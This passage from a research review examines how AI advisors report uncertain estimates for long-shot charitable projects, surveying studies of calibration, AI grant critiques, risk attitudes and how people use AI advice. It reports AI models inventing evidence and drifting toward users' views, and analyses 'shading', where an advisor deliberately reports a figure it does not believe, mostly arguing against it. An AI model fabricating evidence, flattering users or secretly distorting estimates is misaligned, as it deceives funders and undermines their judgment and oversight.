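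The low uncertainty scores partly reflect how the study measured uncertainty. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared the phrases with the variance of each distribution instead of the amount of data it represented, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. All the distributions were also fairly narrow, with standard deviations of at most about seven percentage points, so "somewhat certain" was often a reasonable description. Most of the models were small, and GPT-5.4 was the only large commercial one.

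The study included no likelihoods below 5 percent, so it doesn't show how a model would describe B. Its results still give an advisor a reason to copy B's range directly from the calculation, since the model might use much the same words for a range of 10 to 20 percent as for one from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100.

### Critiques without a basis for their numbers

Grant analysis is closer to an advisor's work than any of these tests. Between May and September 2025, GiveWell asked Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro to find weaknesses in its research on six types of programme, including bed nets, malaria vaccines and syphilis treatment. For each type, the AI produced at least 15 critiques, which GiveWell's researchers reviewed.

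About 15 percent of the critiques were useful. One was that malnourished children are weighed when they are at their worst, so some would gain weight even without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate of the benefit. Most of the other critiques were unlikely to affect its conclusions or were based on misunderstandings of its work, and some relied on invented evidence, such as focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that never took place.

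The AI's estimates of how much each problem mattered were worse than its critiques. It often wrote that an issue "could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15-25%" without a solid basis for the figure. GiveWell's instructions required it to state the size of each effect and its confidence, so it had to give a number even when it had no basis for one. GiveWell suggests that the models' trouble with complex spreadsheets may be part of the reason.

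An advisor that has to complete a formula for B is in the same position. The formula includes the probability that the project stops a pandemic, and a model can easily supply a figure such as "1 in 580". An unfounded 20 percent reduction would not change the choice between A and B, but an unfounded probability could be wrong by a factor of 100.

By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that the share of relevant critiques had risen to about 30 percent, mainly because newer models made things up less and understood its research better. *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, an outside response to the trial, attributes the limitations to the use of a single long prompt and describes a six-stage system of several AI agents. Brendan Phillips of GiveWell thought the critiques were already worth the effort for less-studied programmes and expected a first AI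 review to be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026. But in an August 2026 podcast, GiveWell reported "more limited success" with AI critiques than with the model it trained to catch errors in its cost-effectiveness calculations.

That difference makes sense, because a person can quickly confirm that a spreadsheet formula is wrong but can't so easily confirm the size of an effect no one has measured. B's estimate depends mostly on judgments about the size of such effects.

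### Risk attitudes that depend on the question

An advisor's recommendation can also reflect preferences that the funder does not share. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a version of the St. Petersburg game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize starts at $2 and doubles with each extra toss, so the game's expected value is infinite.

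Huang and colleagues asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play, using two settings for how randomly the models choose their words. At the more random setting, 26 models gave a finite amount, with a median of $10. At the less random setting, 25 did, with a median of $20. People also usually offer small sums, so the models appeared to share human caution about unlikely payoffs.

This caution largely disappeared when the game was limited to 20 tosses. A player who never gets heads wins about $1 million, and the expected value is exactly $21. Huang and colleagues classed 25 or 26 of the 28 models, depending on the setting, as following the expected value.

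The original game is better than the limited one because it always pays at least as much and sometimes more. Yet at the more random setting, at least 12 models must have offered more for the limited game. They seem to have switched between a conventional answer to a famous puzzle and a straightforward calculation. Asking the models to calculate the expected value first made little difference in the original game, where 23 of them still gave finite amounts.

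An AI advisor might therefore be cautious about B when a report describes its potential benefits as practically unlimited, but rank it first when the report puts them at 100 million lives. A funder couldn't assume that either answer reflected a consistent attitude to risk. However, the test involved small amounts of money, and most of the models had to answer with a single number, with reasoning switched off. A model that writes out an analysis for a funder may be more consistent.

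### Present and future charities

Training can also change which causes a model favours. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on 6,000 short stories. In each story, a character argued for helping either people alive today or future generations. Details such as a Yale sweatshirt linked the character to an elite university or a less prestigious one.

The researchers then asked the model to choose between fictional charities and to answer open questions about moral priorities. The table shows how often the model's answers favoured the future.

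| Training | Chose the future-focused charity | Gave a future-focused answer to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | 16.3% | 25.2% |
| Elite characters argue for the future | 71.8% | 54.8% |
| Universities assigned at random | 69.2% | 27.5% |
| Elite characters argue for the present | 44.8% | 21.1% |

The model was more likely to adopt the views of characters from elite universities, although the universities had nothing to do with the arguments. But training on the stories at all had the largest effect on charity choices. Even when both sides had the same mix of universities, the share choosing the future-focused charity rose from 16 to 69 percent. Answers to the open questions hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the shift.

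The stories were designed to discuss these moral views, so ordinary training may have a much smaller effect. The experiment measured which charity the model preferred, but not whether that preference changed its probability estimates. If it did, a model that favoured present-day causes might give B's project a 1 in 3,000 chance of stopping a pandemic instead of 1 in 580, enough to put A ahead. One precaution is to ask the model for the chance that each step of the project works before telling it how many lives are at stake.

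## How people use AI advice, and whether advisors should correct for it

A funder will usually weigh an advisor's estimate for option B against its own views, and perhaps ask a second AI system, before it decides. Experiments on AI advice measure this process in three main ways. *Agreement* is how often people's final answers match the AI's, *accuracy* is how often those answers are right, and *error recovery* is how often people reject a wrong AI answer and find the right one. Someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 60 percent of the time has perfect agreement, 60 percent accuracy and no error recovery.

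Error recovery probably matters most for B, because a funder can't check odds of 1 in 10,000 against a track record.

### Advice that people like but don't follow

People can rate an AI advisor highly and still act much as they would have without it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, about a quarter of whom acted as advisors. The others chatted with ChatGPT-5.5, chatted with another participant or had no conversation, then decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won.

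The average gift was £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. Relative to no advice, the results are compatible with AI advice lowering the average gift by as much as £10 or raising it by as much as £1, so they don't rule out a moderate effect.

Participants rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisors, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. The AI affirmed the person's plan in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for the human advisors. Both kinds of advisor almost never challenged the plan outright.

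The AI's recommendations also changed when it was talking to participants. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in each of 20 trials. When it suggested an amount to a participant, the average was £36.7, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.9. Maier and colleagues attribute the change to the model accommodating the user's perspective.

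An advisor that calculates 743 lives for B on its own might therefore drift toward a higher figure while talking to an excited funder. One precaution is to have it record an estimate before the conversation and explain any later change. The donation study measured behaviour and opinions of the advisor. It can't show whether such drift leads to worse decisions, because there is no correct amount to give.

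### Uncertainty about answers, steps and words

An advisor can state its uncertainty about a whole answer or about parts of it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared these choices in a study of 192 people, who each judged AI answers to eight difficult medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. The answers all came from gpt-4o-mini, a 2024 model, but every group saw the same answers.

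One group saw no information about uncertainty. A second saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning, with a score for each claim that supported or opposed the main one. The last group saw the answer with uncertain words highlighted in red.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
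| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each step of the reasoning | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Individual words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Highlighting individual words significantly increased agreement, although one might expect a warning about uncertainty to reduce it. The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers. No display significantly changed accuracy.

The diagram also made people less likely to check the answer elsewhere. Those who saw it clicked a source link for 32 percent of the questions, compared with 56 percent in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without leaving the page.

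A report that splits B's odds into a 5.8 percent chance of a pandemic and a 1 in 580 chance of stopping it, with a confidence rating for each, would resemble this diagram. It might make the funder less likely to ask a specialist about the second number, which is the weaker estimate, so the advisor should explicitly recommend asking one.

The study can't fully separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of how confidence was measured, because the highlighting used the probabilities the model assigned to its words, while the other displays used confidence levels the model generated as text.

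Replacing numbers with categories can help or hurt, depending on where the boundaries between categories fall. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (2026), Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt asked 104 people to choose replies to customers' emails. An AI ranked eight possible replies and showed its confidence in each as a decimal or as a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, it ranked the correct reply second.

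In one of these cases, the wrong reply scored 0.50 and the correct one 0.24, which appeared as yellow and red lights. About 96 percent of people who saw decimals answered correctly, compared with 84 percent of those who saw lights. In the other, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. This time, 88 percent of people who saw lights answered correctly, compared with 66 percent of those who saw decimals. Two emails are too few to justify recommending either format, but they show how a category boundary can make a difference look larger or smaller than it is.

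### Catching the AI's mistakes

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured error recovery directly. In their first study, 27 people solved visual pattern puzzles, then saw an AI's answer and then an explanation of it. Accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent after they saw the answer and was 49 percent after the explanation, but confidence rose only after the explanation.

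The next two studies compared forms of support, with only 20 people in each group. The AI was right on six questions out of ten. In one study, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools.

| What people saw | Accepted correct AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
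| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped people use its correct answers and reject its wrong ones, and only the people who saw explanations did better than the AI's 60 percent. Even so, they left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

The pattern was different when 100 people solved visual puzzles. People who saw AI explanations recovered from 16 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 38 percent for those who saw probabilities. With such small groups, that difference was not statistically significant. People were much more accurate with any of the four forms of AI support than without AI, but no form was reliably better than another.

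One plausible reason for the contrast is that readers can check a logical explanation against the text of the question. A funder could similarly notice if an explanation of B multiplied by the chance of success twice, but could not tell from the explanation alone whether 1 in 580 should have been 1 in 5,800.

### An advisor that sometimes declines

An advisor might decline to give a weak estimate. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how declining to advise affects people's response to later advice. The 455 participants they analysed each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. An AI advised one group on every decision but showed the other group "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. Instructions had already explained that the AI would advise only when its input was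 likely to help.

Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial expertise highly, those whose advisor had sometimes declined to give advice switched to its recommendation 53.3 percent of the time, compared with 38.2 percent for those who had always received advice. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1 percent and 73.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

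The selective advisor seems to have prevented self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. When their first answer was wrong, experts who always received advice accepted it 57 percent of the time early on and 41 percent later. Experts with the selective advisor accepted it 61 percent of the time early on and 67 percent later. They also reported less mental effort.

Professional grantmakers may resemble these experts, so an advisor that screens thousands of ideas might keep their attention better by commenting on fewer ideas. But Wolczynski and colleagues made sure that the advice was always correct, so their experiment can't show whether people would also accept wrong advice more often.

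The AI also chose at random when to decline to give an estimate, whereas a real advisor would decline mostly on speculative projects. Declining to estimate B would probably lead a funder who has an estimate for A to choose A. The advisor could instead withhold only the single figure for B and report that B is better if its odds are above 1 in 50,000.

### Testing the three reports

None of these experiments involved rare, very large payoffs or compared raw, adjusted and full-distribution reports. To run an experiment that does both, researchers would need to know the right answer. They could invent projects whose true expected values follow B's wider prior, then add errors of about a factor of ten to produce the raw estimates.

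Participants, ideally grantmakers, would first see the true values of 100 earlier projects, which would give them a prior. Each would then make 20 choices between A and a project like B. One group would receive raw reports, a second would receive adjusted reports with a label, a third would receive the same adjusted reports without the label, and a fourth would receive full distributions. The instructions should tell everyone to save as many lives as possible in expectation, because otherwise a participant who chose A out of caution would appear to have made a mistake. The researchers should score the choices by expected lives saved rather than by simulated outcomes, since nearly every long shot would fail in a simulation.

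Some rounds could test whether people discount an estimate that has already been adjusted. If the adjusted estimate is only slightly above A's 2,000 lives, people who choose A are probably discounting that estimate a second time. In other rounds, the AI could deliberately make a mistake, such as multiplying by the chance of success twice, to test how well people recover from it.

Groups of 20 would be much too small. If each person's choices are as strongly correlated as Villavicencio and colleagues assumed when they planned their study, an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in correct choices from 60 to 70 percent would require about 85 people per group. Detecting a rise from 60 to 65 percent would require about 350.

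### Moving the number to offset the reader

If such an experiment showed that readers predictably overreact or underreact to a number, an advisor could change the number to compensate. This is called *shading*. The advisor reports a figure it does not believe so that the reader ends up with the figure the advisor thinks is right. One argument for shading is that a funder's decision affects lives, and a funder who misreads an accurate number may save nobody. Another is that no format is entirely neutral, since even the way an advisor writes the odds can influence a choice.

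Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, work out the best shaded number for a reader who averages the advice with a prior. If *r* is where the advisor wants the reader to end up and μ₀ is the reader's prior mean, the advisor should report

*r* + (*r* − μ₀)/*k*,

where *k* is the weight the reader puts on the advice divided by the weight on the prior.

For B, suppose the funder has the narrower prior and will shrink any figure it receives. The advisor wants the funder to end up with an adjusted estimate of 743 lives. This corresponds to a median of 437, or 2.64 on the log scale, which is 0.34 above the prior median of 2.30. The funder gives the estimate one fifth of the weight, so *k* is 0.25. The formula gives 2.64 + 0.34/0.25 = 4, or 10,000 lives.

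That is B's raw estimate. An advisor that expects the funder to shrink its figure can therefore report 10,000 unadjusted and label it as raw.

Correcting for other biases would require an advisor to distort its estimates. The federal officials in Toma and Bell's experiment valued a programme with five times the impact only 1.7 times as much. To make them value B at five times A, an advisor would have to report that B saves about 131 times as many lives as A, or about 262,000 lives at $38 each. People in Vivalt and Coville's study tended to give good news more weight than bad, so the size of the distortion might also have to depend on what the reader expected.

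### The City Manager experiment

Liu and Sinchaisri are mainly concerned with readers who also consult a second AI. They tested one form of shading in a game that 69 people played as part of a university course. Participants forecast figures for a city, such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They made a first forecast, saw recommendations that supposedly came from the city's own AI and a personal AI assistant, and then made a final forecast. The researchers had set all the recommendations in advance.

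In some rounds, the city's AI offset the personal AI's error exactly. For example, if the true answer was 500 and the personal AI recommended 560, the city's AI recommended 440. Participants did not know about this policy.

The average error in the final forecast was 24.9 with the offsetting advice and 30.3 with plain advice. The difference of about 5.5 has a 95 percent interval from 15.4 in favour of offsetting to 4.5 against it, so the experiment doesn't establish that offsetting helped. The researchers also calculated the offset from the true answer, which no real advisor could do.

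Offsetting left a sizeable error because people did not simply average the two recommendations. In similar rounds with plain advice, people's final forecasts put about 35 percent of the weight on their own first forecast, 37 percent on the city's AI and 28 percent on the personal AI.

Averaging the two recommendations in the plain rounds would have been simpler and produced an error of 25.0, almost the same as people achieved with the secret offset. The city's AI could have openly suggested averaging, although nobody tested whether people would have followed that suggestion.

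### Readers who differ and readers who adapt

An advisor that adjusts its estimates to correct for how people use them has to guess what each reader will do. In ten rounds of the game, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's recommendation. Of the 69 participants, 20 never saw it and three saw it every time.

In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, an advisor who corrects for readers' use of a personal AI can help some readers by misleading others. Suppose the personal AI's estimate is 100 units too high, half of readers consult it, and readers use the weights from the experiment. If readers' first forecasts are right on average, the advisor minimizes the average squared error by reporting a number about 26 units too low. Readers who consult the personal AI then end up 18 units too high, instead of 28 with unadjusted advice. Those who don't consult it end up 13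 units too low, when unadjusted advice would have left them with the right answer.

Reports on B would also reach readers who discount estimates differently. Suppose an advisor believes B is worth 743 lives but expects the funder to divide any long-shot estimate by ten, so it reports 7,430. If the funder forwards the report to a board that takes the figure at face value, the board will wrongly choose B over A.

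Readers can also learn to correct for the distortion. Liu and Sinchaisri assume that people treat the advice as honest and do not try to decode it, but a funder that discovered the tenfold inflation could divide by 100 instead and value B at 74 lives. The advisor would then have to inflate its next estimate even more, and funders could not interpret any estimate without guessing the advisor's strategy. Reviews of past grants would also become less useful, because a wrong prediction could come from either a bad estimate or deliberate distortion.

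The most serious objection to adjusting the estimate is that a funder that sees only the final number can't tell whether the advisor changed it to correct a misreading or to favour a cause it prefers. In the model, the formula is the same whether the advisor's target is the truth or an objective of its own. An advisor can avoid this problem by leaving the number alone and adding something readers can check, such as the comparison or the cost per person that Toma and Bell tested.

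Shading is less objectionable if the funder asks for it. A funder that knows it discounts long shots too heavily could ask for a second figure that offsets this habit. If the advisor reports both figures and explains the difference, it deceives nobody.

### What developers ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgment where their instructions run out and remain faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency in the Spec mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand,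 choose and act for themselves.

The Spec also addresses models that try to anticipate what people really want. OpenAI warns that a model which decides this privately "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment", in a passage quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's decision as a decision already made. The warning fits shading closely, because a shading advisor predicts what the funder ought to conclude and chooses a number to produce that conclusion.

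An advisor could not easily defend an inflated estimate for B on the grounds that it would save more lives. In March 2026, OpenAI described benefiting humanity as its own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously".

Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with the Model Spec's reliance on principles and rules of action. An approach based on character would require considering what an honest advisor would do, and it is hard to see how such an advisor could secretly give a client a number it did not believe.

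Reporting an adjusted figure without a label is a less clear case. If the advisor's best estimate for B is 743 lives, reporting 743 is truthful in a way that reporting 7,430 is not. But the advisor made an adjustment based on a prior it is uncertain about, and leaving out both the adjustment and the uncertainty seems to fall short of OpenAI's definition of transparency. It also makes it harder for the funder to apply its own judgment. If the funder had asked for the expected value as calculated, 743 would be the wrong answer.

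Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Adjusting an estimate without saying so could be one of those difficult cases, because a model might treat the adjustment as ordinary good judgment and not disclose it.
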